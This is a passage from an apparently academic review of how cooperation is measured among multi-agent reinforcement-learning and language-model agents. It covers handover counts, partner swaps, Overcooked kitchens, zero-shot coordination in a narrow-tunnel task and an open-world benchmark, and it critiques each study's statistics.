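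In another experiment, Cardei and colleagues trained three methods with a penalty for every agent that lost a contest over a job. Contests became 22%, 12% and 4% less frequent, while the return from the jobs themselves changed by less than 0.4%. Contests are still worth counting because the harm they do depends on the rules. Here, an agent loses one step when it picks the same job as another. The same habit would do much more harm in the corner swap, where a collision strands both agents for good.

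The contrast was starker in level-based foraging. With two agents that could see the whole board, two learning methods had nearly the same return, 0.984 and 0.994, but 53% of attempts to collect food failed with the first method and 19% with the second.

Only 3% of the first method's attempts failed because the agents beside the food, though strong enough together, didn't act at the same time. In nearly all the other failures, the agents beside the food were too weak, which would happen if one agent arrived early and kept trying until its partner came. The return was close to the maximum of 1, so failed attempts don't seem to have reduced it, and repeating them may just have been a way of waiting. The second method also collected 16% more food per step, which is firmer evidence that it worked better.

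A low rate of interference can be just as misleading, because robots that do little work rarely get in each other's way. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, one method had only 0.16% of attempts to move forward blocked, but its robots made an average of 0.12 deliveries in 500 steps. Under another method, robots blocked each other 14 times as often and made 2.7 deliveries.

### Counting who depends on whom

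*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures cooperation more directly, by counting the times one agent's action makes another's possible. In its version of the Overcooked kitchen, one cook might put an onion on the counter and the other might pick it up. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks do not just pass it back and forth.

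One study tested four programs designed to work with unfamiliar partners (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) in two kitchens. Making soup required both cooks in the first kitchen, but either cook could make it alone in the second. There, two copies of COLE earned 120 points with an average of 10.2 constructive handovers, while two copies of HSP earned the same score with an average of 1.8.

The researchers also recruited 36 people to cook with these programs. The correlation between points and constructive handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was necessary, but only 0.19 where it was optional.

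The first correlation is almost guaranteed. In the kitchen that required cooperation, the best teams scored 100 points with 20 handovers, or 120 points with 24 or 25. If a soup is worth the usual 20 points, that is about four handovers per soup, as expected if three onions and a plate had to cross the counter. The second correlation is more informative because the rules there didn't tie points to handovers.

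Rejected offers give a better idea than the score of how the programs treat a partner. In the optional kitchen, Biswas and colleagues paired each program with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for it. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored them all. With human partners, the programs ignored 70–98% of offers in this kitchen, but only 37–41% in the one where they could not cook alone. The programs could use a partner's help, but mostly did so when they could not make soup without it.

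Still, more handovers are not necessarily better. When Biswas and colleagues rewarded three of the programs for constructive handovers during training, the programs made more of them but earned about the same reward for the cooking itself. The count also leaves out cooperation in which nothing changes hands. In the corner swap, an agent can cooperate by going round the centre, which leaves it free for its partner. A perfect swap would still count as zero, because the centre was already free and so none of the agent's actions made its partner's move possible.

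*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics instead of handovers to examine trained agents in 37 cooperative tasks, all meant to test how agents coordinate when each sees only part of the situation. Agents with memory reliably did better than agents without it in only 43% of the tasks. In the rest, reacting to what an agent could currently see was usually enough.

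One measure is how closely two agents' actions match at the same moment, given what both can see. Another is whether one agent's past behaviour helps predict the other's next action. Fixed roles or an arbitrary convention can raise the first measure. The second is stronger evidence that an agent responds to its partner, although past behaviour can help predict the next action for other reasons.

Neither measure would work on the corner swap as it stands. Both measure how much knowing about one agent reduces uncertainty about the other's actions. On that board, the agent that predicts its partner always starts from the same position and always goes round. Because its action is never uncertain, both measures are zero or undefined, even though the agent chose its route entirely because of its forecast. To see that dependence, a researcher has to vary some part of the test, most obviously the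 partner.

### Changing the partner

A partner swap pairs agents from separate training runs. If the score falls, the original pairs may have relied on conventions that only they shared. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned brittle conventions together and then failed with partners that did not adapt to them.

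But a fall in the score can have another cause. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five kitchens and tested every pairing. They then trained ten more the same way, except that each practice episode began from a position that had come up in a game between two different agents. These agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so no two could develop a shared convention.

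| Kitchen | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With other agents, after training from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the last three kitchens, agents did much worse with other partners than with copies of themselves, but practice from varied positions recovered most of the loss. So most of the original failures came from unfamiliar situations. An agent could get stuck when its partner put a plate in an unusual place, even though the agent still had everything it needed to make soup.

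Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always even for one animal and odd for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and can always work out the animal, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Agents that learned together still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used.

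A small drop in score with a new partner doesn't prove that an agent is flexible either. Swapping partners made almost no difference in the first two kitchens, probably because there are few good ways to work there and separate agents arrive at similar ones.

If unfamiliar positions cause many failures, it makes sense to look for the worst ones. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this by comparing what the agents expect. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much of it they will get. With two agents, the method computes

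D(s) = | max Q₁(s, a) − max Q₂(s, a) |

where each maximum is over that agent's own actions. It then runs only the starting positions where D is unusually large, roughly the top tenth. In a game where one agent tells another which landmark to visit, this method, combined with an evolutionary search for bad starts, found failures in 23% of the episodes it ran, compared with 5% for random starts.

The method did not help in every game. In a zombie-fighting game, the agents never disagreed by much in most of the failures. "Failure" here also means only an unusually low reward. In one set of tests, agents collided in 48% of the failed episodes and 22% of the others, so about half of the failures involved no collision. The method also depends on the agents sharing a reward. In the corner swap with separate rewards, the agent going straight should expect 8 points and the one going round 7, so their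 estimates should differ even when their plans fit together perfectly.

### A checklist for two-agent studies

A researcher might use the 3×3 swap or the task with one known apple to argue that agents cooperate better when they predict their partner. These checks would make that claim much stronger.

| Check | Passing on the 3×3 board | One known apple | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
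| Baselines | One agent alone; agents that keep right; agents that allow for random moves | One agent alone; agents that always take the known apple; agents that always search | A fixed habit does as well |
| Partner swaps | Partners from other runs; a partner that goes round | Partners from other runs; a partner that ignores the apple or is too far away to win it | The agent succeeds only with its usual partner, or yields when it has no need to |
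| Seeds | Separate training runs, or new starts and targets if nothing is random | The same, with enough episodes to average out luck | The effect appears in only a few runs |
| Process measures | Arrivals, extra steps, and crashes per meeting | Apples eaten, contested, and left to the partner | Agents avoid conflict by doing nothing |
| Coverage of states | Positions and joint actions tried | The same, for each arrangement of apples | Agents mostly prefer moves they have never tried |

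Cheap baselines matter most on the smallest boards, where simple habits work well. They are also what the 3×3 study of planning agents lacked.

Agents that succeed in self-play can fail when they swap partners. On the board without diagonal steps, suppose five of ten training runs produce agents that travel clockwise and five produce agents that travel anticlockwise. Every pair succeeds in self-play. When agents are paired across runs, only four of each agent's nine possible partners travel the same way, so success falls to 4/9, or 44%. The researcher could then retrain the agents from positions that arose in the mixed games. If the swapped pairs improve, unfamiliar positions were part of the problem, and if they don't, clashing conventions are the likelier cause.

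Those 45 swapped pairs come from ten runs, so they do not count as 45 independent results. Similarly, Gross and colleagues repeated each test 25 times on the same trained agents. The repeats show how reliable the search for failures is, but not whether newly trained agents would fail in the same way.

The number of runs also limits what a statistical test can find. Atif and Atif compared methods with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between matched runs. If all ten runs point the same way, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

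p = 2 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

The correction for 24 comparisons requires the strongest result to have a p-value no higher than 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. Ten runs just meet that threshold if they all agree. Nine runs cannot, because their smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. With five runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.06, which would be too high even for a single comparison.

When chance affects each episode, the researcher needs many episodes as well as several runs. In the two-step version of the apple task, for example, searching is a sacrifice only because it yields 0.44 apples on average instead of 0.5. Measuring that difference with a margin of error no larger than the difference itself would require about 500 episodes of each choice.

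Researchers should choose the denominator of a process measure as carefully as the count. An agent that never leaves its corner never crashes, so crashes per episode would make it look considerate. Crashes per meeting, reported with the number of arrivals, would show that it isn't taking part. In the apple task, researchers should count an apple as given up only if the agent could have won it.

Coverage is easy to check on a board this small. A program that tried the swap's 5,832 combinations of positions and joint actions at random, with equal chances, would need about 54,000 steps on average to try each at least once. Real training can take much longer because it visits some combinations far more often than others. The researcher can avoid this by starting some episodes in each of the 72 positions. Planning agents that already know the rules do not need this practice, but the researcher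 should still test them from every position.

### Judgement in the choice of measures

A researcher who adds enough measures will eventually find one that favours a preferred method. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves the choice of measures to the researcher's judgement. Atif and Atif used seven measures in 24 combinations. If they had tested each measure separately in each combination at the 5% level, with no correction and no real effects, they should have expected about eight of the 168 tests to be significant by chance.

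Reporting only the return does not avoid the problem, because the designer chose the reward too. For example, a designer who scores the 3×3 swap only by when the last agent arrives has decided that an unnecessary detour doesn't matter. The reward design in Cardei and colleagues' work reflects a similar choice, since it has no direct penalty for contests over jobs.

A better response is to limit how far the choice can be adjusted to fit the results. Atif and Atif did this by fixing their predictions, measures and minimum effect sizes before they looked at coordination, and by reporting the predictions that failed. They still had to decide whether to test agents with or without random moves, and their main prediction failed with random moves but held without them. They reported both results, so readers can see how much the verdict depended on that decision.

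Some checks also need less interpretation than others. To judge whether a pair hunts "together", a researcher has to define the word, for example by how close both predators must be. Checking whether an agent still reaches its target with a new partner requires no such definition, although someone has to choose the partner. On a tiny board, a researcher can publish every move of every episode, so anyone who prefers another definition can apply it to the same games.

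## Tests on larger grids, new partners and richer tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from small grids, partners the designer supplied, and tasks that pose a single difficulty. Researchers have changed each of these, usually one at a time, to see whether agents still coordinate.

### Larger boards

The number of possible arrangements grows much faster with board size for a group than for one agent. If each of k agents can stand on any of N cells and has m actions, there are about Nᵏ arrangements of the agents and mᵏ joint actions. Going from 6×6 to 15×15 gives one agent about six times as many cells and two agents about 39 times as many arrangements. Adding a third agent on the larger board multiplies the arrangements by another 225 and, with five actions each, raises the number of joint actions from 25 to 125. Training that covers a small board may therefore cover very little of a larger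 one, as happened on Atif and Atif's 8×8 board.

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) enlarged a board on which two agents must stand on two different goals. The agents and goals start in random cells. An agent can stay still or move in four directions. It knows its own coordinates but sees its partner and the goals only when they are close. The two agents share a reward of 1 for success, lose 0.01 per step, and lose 0.1 if both stand on the same goal. An episode ends after 200 steps.

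The goals move between episodes, which also adds to the number of possible situations. There are about 707,000 starting arrangements on the 6×6 board, 47 million on the 10×10 board and 1.25 billion on the 15×15 board. Hill and colleagues say the largest board has over five times as many states as the 10×10 board. That is right if only the agents' positions are counted, but with the goals included it has about 26 times as many.

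They compared three kinds of learner. The first sends no messages. The second sends one bit per step, and the agents have to develop its meaning through training. The third uses a learned model to simulate its own next three steps and compresses this plan into a message of eight symbols. On the two larger boards, agents could see two cells away.

| Board | No messages | One-bit message | Message about the plan |
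|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

On the 6×6 board, the one-bit agents succeeded 89.4% of the time when they could see everything and 31.9% when they could see three cells away. Those figures don't belong in the same series, because the agents' range of vision was different. The message also made little difference when the agents had full vision. Replacing it with a constant zero lowered success only to 88.6%, a difference that would take about 12,000 episodes per condition to distinguish from chance.

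The task doesn't require communication, although Hill and colleagues infer that it does from the zeros in the first column. An agent that walks up and down the 15×15 board in lanes five cells apart passes within two cells of every goal in about 50 steps. If both agents do this, each stopping on the first free goal it finds and walking past occupied ones, they finish well within the limit, though they need a rule for when both reach the same goal at once. Even two agents that wander at random on the 10×10 board should succeed in roughly 3% of episodes, so the silent agents' score of 0.0% suggests that their training failed.

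The third method's success is more convincing because it barely dropped on the larger board, but it is less clear that sending plans was the reason. Its messages have eight symbols with eight possible values each, so they carry 24 bits, compared with one bit for the rival method. In further tests, larger messages did not help the rival, which succeeded more than 1% of the time only when its messages had two or three possible values. But the study has no agent that uses the longer, structured message to report what it currently sees, so it lacks the comparison described in its title.

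### From small maps to warehouses

Agents can learn well on a large board without transferring anything they learned on a small one. Researchers studying robot traffic test for transfer directly by training agents on small maps and using the same agents on large ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) reports one of the strongest results. Its agents trained on small tiles and then moved to large maps of warehouses, sorting centres and cities without retraining. On the warehouse and sorting maps, they matched the throughput of a leading learned planner while running 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, and came within 1.3% of another strong planner. On maps of Berlin and Paris, they beat a version of the learned planner, although they had not trained on any part of either city. However, the researchers did help the agents with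 each new map by computing a table of distances to the goals beforehand.

Other results depend more on how much the new map resembles the old ones. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) describes a planner trained on two warehouse maps, with 32 to 512 agents, and then tested on three huge ones. It did poorly on the map whose layout differed most from the others. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a policy trained with four robots kept a high success rate with up to eight on a difficult layout, but the rate fell steeply beyond ten robots and the policy failed at eighteen. Changing one of the training layouts raised its success rate across layouts from 34.3% to 57.9%, with a similar amount of training.

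A way of avoiding collisions on a small grid can also work on a large one, and the map's shape and how crowded it is seem to matter at least as much as the number of cells. But the robots in such a fleet all run the same policy, so none has to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

### Language models that have never met

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, by Adrian Hayler, Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues at Oxford, tests agents with new partners on nine minimal tasks, each meant to isolate one difficulty. "Zero-shot" means that the agents have to coordinate without having trained together or talked to each other.

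The study uses language models in two ways. A text agent reads a description of the game and what has happened so far, and picks one action at a time. A code agent reads the description once and writes a program for both players. In self-play, the two halves of one program play together. In cross-play, the researchers combine halves from programs A and B in both possible ways and average the results:

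score(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

Here J is the total reward, and A₁ is program A's instructions for player 1. The prompt told the models that they would play with independently written partners and should aim for a high cross-play score.

One task, the narrow tunnel, is similar to the corner swap. The agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to change places. The middle tile holds one agent, and the others hold two. On each turn, both agents choose left, right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves, and an agent on the middle tile can't swap directly with one beside it. The pair loses a point per turn until both have crossed. One agent has to wait beside the middle tile while the other comes through, so the best crossing takes six turns and scores −5.

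The code agents ran on five models. The table shows their average scores in the tunnel.

| Model that wrote the program | Two halves of one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.0 | −5.0 | −17.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.2 | −5.2 | −17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | −68.3 | −34.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 |
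| Average | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

Four of the five models wrote programs whose two halves crossed almost perfectly when paired with each other. Problems arose when the halves came from different programs, mostly in pairs that included one of Claude's or DeepSeek's. Even two of Claude's own programs often clashed. Their average score of −68.3 is what would result if one of three pairs crossed perfectly and the other two each stayed stuck until they had lost 100 points.

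The clash can easily be reconstructed from the models' written reasoning. One program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the agent heading right give way, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that agent priority. Either rule works well if both agents follow it. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT's controls the agent heading left, both agents wait. If the programs swap roles, both agents move forward and block each other. Each model had described its rule as a natural convention that an independent partner would also find.

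A program could avoid this by tossing a coin. Suppose an agent beside the free middle tile enters with probability 1/2 on each turn, and waits if its partner is already there. With a partner that does the same, exactly one of them enters on half the turns, so they lose one extra turn on average and score −6. The result is also −6 with a partner that always pushes or always waits. A fixed priority rule scores −5 if the partner shares it and −100 if the partner has the opposite rule, so with a probability p of a match it is better only if

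−5p − 100(1 − p) > −6, or p > 0.99

A model would have to be about 99% sure that its convention was the obvious one. GPT-5.2 did use random delays in its program for another task, in which a bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long.

Text agents took longer to cross but rarely got stuck. Paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.6 and GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9. Both averages were worse than those of the same models' programs when paired with their own other half. GPT-5.2 failed in one of 50 episodes and Grok 4.1 Fast in none. The researchers did not pair text agents from different models in the tunnel. They tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, but not in the tunnel.

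### Wording and shared principles

Many of the code agents' conventions came from the words in the game's description. The clearest case is Cat and Dog, in which one player can either send a free but ambiguous signal, a light that is on or off, or give up points to show its partner the answer. Showing the answer guarantees 5 points. The signal earns 10 if both players read it the same way and loses 10 if they don't, so it is the better choice only if they agree more than 75% of the time.

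Code agents often put the two animals and the two states of the light in order and matched first with first, but they disagreed about the order. Some matched "cat" with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". The average score fell from 9.8 when both halves came from the same program to −0.5 when they came from different models. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German for dog, *Hund*, comes before *Katze* (cat).

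Small changes in wording also affected what text agents did, although the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models chose the safe option more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, chose it less often.

Action names can also help agents coordinate, but only when the habit they suggest happens to fit a good plan. In one small card game, the first player can use actions A and C to signal card 1 or card 2, and either pairing works equally well. Code agents from different models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.5 out of 10, more than the 8 points the safe action guarantees. In another version, only the reverse pairing always earns 10. Some models found it and others kept the alphabetical pairing, and the average fell to 6.5.

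The researchers then added a short statement of shared principles to every agent's prompt. Under their hand-written version, agents should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well have meant something else, or a role that two similar players could have swapped. In Cat and Dog, this led text agents on four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the safe option in every pairing. The code agents' average score in pairings between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5.

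In the tunnel, the principles made little difference to the text agents. The code agents' average between models improved from −21.8 to −16.0, but both figures are too uncertain to establish a real gain. The lack of a clear improvement is not surprising, because the tunnel has no safe option. One agent has to go first, and the principles advise against assigning roles that could be reversed. On the fragile bridge, Grok's failure rate with a copy of itself rose from 14% to 30%, with each agent waiting for the other to step on.

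The principles also did harm in a ten-round version of the signalling game, where players can learn each other's code as they go. Grok's score with a copy of itself fell from 95.8 to 50, which is what agents earn by choosing the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that this is too cautious, but prefer it to confident guesses that end in disaster. They also had a program search for a better statement of the principles. The resulting version, which advises actions that make sense under several interpretations by the partner, improved on the hand-written one for Grok and brought modest gains when different models played together.

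If developers can agree on a set of principles, they can also agree that the agent heading right goes first. With that one-sentence rule, every pair would score −5 in the tunnel. The rule would not help in Cat and Dog, and developers can write such rules only for situations they foresee.

### Necessary but not sufficient?

Hayler and colleagues argue that an agent must do well on their simple tasks to coordinate robustly in the real world, but that doing well on them doesn't guarantee it. Their evidence comes partly from a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

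In Hanabi, players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play each colour's cards in order. The reduced version has three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 a hint identifying its 1s, because GPT-5.2 could play one of them, a red 1. The hint also covered a yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 treated hints as pointing only to playable cards, so it played the yellow 1 and lost the game. As in Cat and Dog, each player relied on a convention that the other did not share.

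There is good evidence that passing a toy task is not sufficient for doing well on a richer one. With the shared principles in their prompts, text agents played Cat and Dog safely every time, but neither version of the principles improved their scores in reduced Hanabi, even though the researchers regard Cat and Dog as a simplified model of Hanabi. The agents may have passed Cat and Dog only because the prompt steered them away from signals, but that would still be a case of passing a toy task without a more general skill.

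The Hanabi result is weaker evidence that agents must succeed on the small task to cope elsewhere. It shows that the same models fail at both games for similar reasons. To show that success is necessary, researchers would have to look for agents that fail the small task but cope elsewhere, and find none.

One of the study's own results is close to a counterexample. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 53% of single-round games of Cat and Dog with a copy of itself, but only 4% of the ten-round games. With several rounds, an agent can see how its partner used a signal and adjust. The code agents still did poorly with repetition. Their average score in games between models was 25.5, about half of what the safe option would have earned.

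Talking could also help. In the tunnel, one agent could say "you go first". Two polite agents might say it at the same time, but they could try again, and a delay of a few turns would be much better than a deadlock.

Traffic rules are a third solution. Hayler and colleagues mention a 2024 video of two Waymo cars that hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. They rightly use it to show that the tunnel captures a real problem. They also note that the same caution works very well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead, so a car can fail the symmetrical case and still manage most narrow passages. Both cars belonged to Waymo, which could prevent the standoff with a priority rule.

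The claim is easier to defend if "robust" means coping even without communication, a rule or a second attempt. An agent that gets stuck in the toy tunnel would then get stuck in any real tunnel with the same conditions. The toy tunnel is therefore a useful test for one kind of breakdown, but failing it doesn't show that an agent would coordinate badly in general.

### Kitchens with something to communicate

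The older Overcooked kitchens were popular tests of coordination with strangers, but agents failed there mainly because a new partner led them into unfamiliar positions. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to the design, in which both cooks see the whole kitchen and nothing happens at random. Neither cook has anything to tell the other, and the pair can succeed by each following a fixed sequence of moves, as long as the two sequences are compatible.

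Their replacement, OvercookedV2, limits how far the cooks can see and shows the required recipe to only one of them. In one kind of kitchen, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner for a small penalty. In another, there is no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered dish was right, so they could develop a code as they work. In a third, the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the informed cook puts in the pot.

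The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind, for ten agents that trained separately.

| How the partner can learn the recipe | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With other agents, after training from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button with a small penalty | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Feedback after each delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Watching the ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 |

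In the first two kitchens, agents that had practiced from varied positions still did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. They had developed private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that new partners could not interpret. Two methods designed for such partners did not solve the problem, averaging no more than 47 with other agents in any of these kitchens.

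In the third kitchen, unlike in the others, varied practice recovered more than half of the loss. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests a new training method on this kitchen and leaves the others to future research. A good score there could again come partly from handling unfamiliar positions.

### Training on many layouts

If unfamiliar positions are a large part of the problem, an agent might learn to work with new partners by training on many different layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by training agents only with copies of themselves, but on a new layout in every episode.

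Their first test is a small grid without walls. Two agents start on opposite sides and have to occupy two different green cells, each the same distance from both agents. They lose 1 point per step and gain 3 for each step they stand on separate green cells. Agents trained on this one layout tend to learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when a partner from another run has learned the opposite. Agents trained with a varied population of partners did better on the original layout but failed when the researchers moved the starting positions and goals.

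The agents that trained on random layouts had never seen the original one, but with new partners they scored 0.931 there. An ideal agent that responds perfectly to its partner would lose three steps on the way and collect 2 points on each of the other 97. Out of a maximum of 200, that is

(97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 0.955

Each step of delay lowers the score by 0.015, so the agents took about one and a half steps more than the ideal. They may sometimes have headed for the same cell and then corrected themselves. The agents can recover from such mistakes on this grid because they have 100 steps and a collision never leaves them stuck.

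The method may work partly because, in most random layouts, one way of dividing the goals is clearly shorter, which would encourage agents trained separately to learn the same rule. This would not explain the result on the original layout, where all the distances are equal. The agents there probably had to react to each other.

Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. In a study with people, agents trained on these kitchens scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated them as more cooperative than agents trained by any other method. But each new kitchen has the same rules and the same job, so the result covers new layouts and new partners, much like the evidence that people keep using their way of passing each other on a new board. It doesn't show that agents can cooperate on a different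 kind of task.

### An open world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) combines many kinds of task in one world, called ALEM. Three agents explore nine levels, where they gather resources, make tools, trade, build and fight. They can send messages, and each specialises in one role. At the hardest setting, an agent that attempts another agent's speciality succeeds only 10% of the time.

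Some jobs need several agents, and the program changes which jobs these are in every episode. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. In a synchronous job, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. The benchmark scores coordination and everything else separately, each as a percentage of the highest possible reward.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in teams of identical copies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three versions of Gemma 4, two of Llama 3 and six of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. The table shows some results at the hardest setting.

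| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 was second best at ordinary tasks but worse at coordination than much smaller models, so general skill in this world does not guarantee teamwork. The human team's scores are not an upper limit, because it played only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. The models date from early 2026 or before and include no Claude models, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

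Scores varied with the type of job. Handovers were easier than jobs that gave no reward unless agents acted in the same step, because the second agent in a handover has some time to respond. On the same-step jobs, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best models 9%. Building was the hardest type, requiring agents to collect materials, make the right tools, meet at a site and act together. Gemini earned 7% of the available reward for building, and no other model earned more than 2%. The trained agents earned nothing from it, perhaps because they would have had to find the whole sequence by trial and error.

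The researchers also removed parts of the set-up at the hardest setting. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. This supports the idea that agents can use conversation to solve problems they would otherwise handle badly. More of Gemini's messages dealt with timing (36%, compared with 22% of Gemma's).

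Tessera and colleagues then tested six teams of mixed models. These teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on ordinary tasks than the same models averaged when teamed with copies of themselves. The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their conventions and plans, much as the tunnel programs did.

Differences in skill could produce the same pattern even if the agents don't clash. Suppose a strong agent manages its part of any job 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. If either agent alone can complete an ordinary task, two strong agents succeed 96% of the time and two weak ones 36%, an average of 66%, while a mixed pair succeeds 84% of the time. If a job needs both agents, two strong ones succeed 64% of the time and two weak ones 4%, an average of 34%, while a mixed pair succeeds only 16% of the time. The mixed pair looks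 better at ordinary tasks and worse at coordination because only the coordination tasks need two capable agents. A real clash would be easier to detect if the mixed teams combined only models that score about the same in teams made up of one model, such as Gemma 4 31B at 8.8% and Qwen 3.6 27B at 7.2%.
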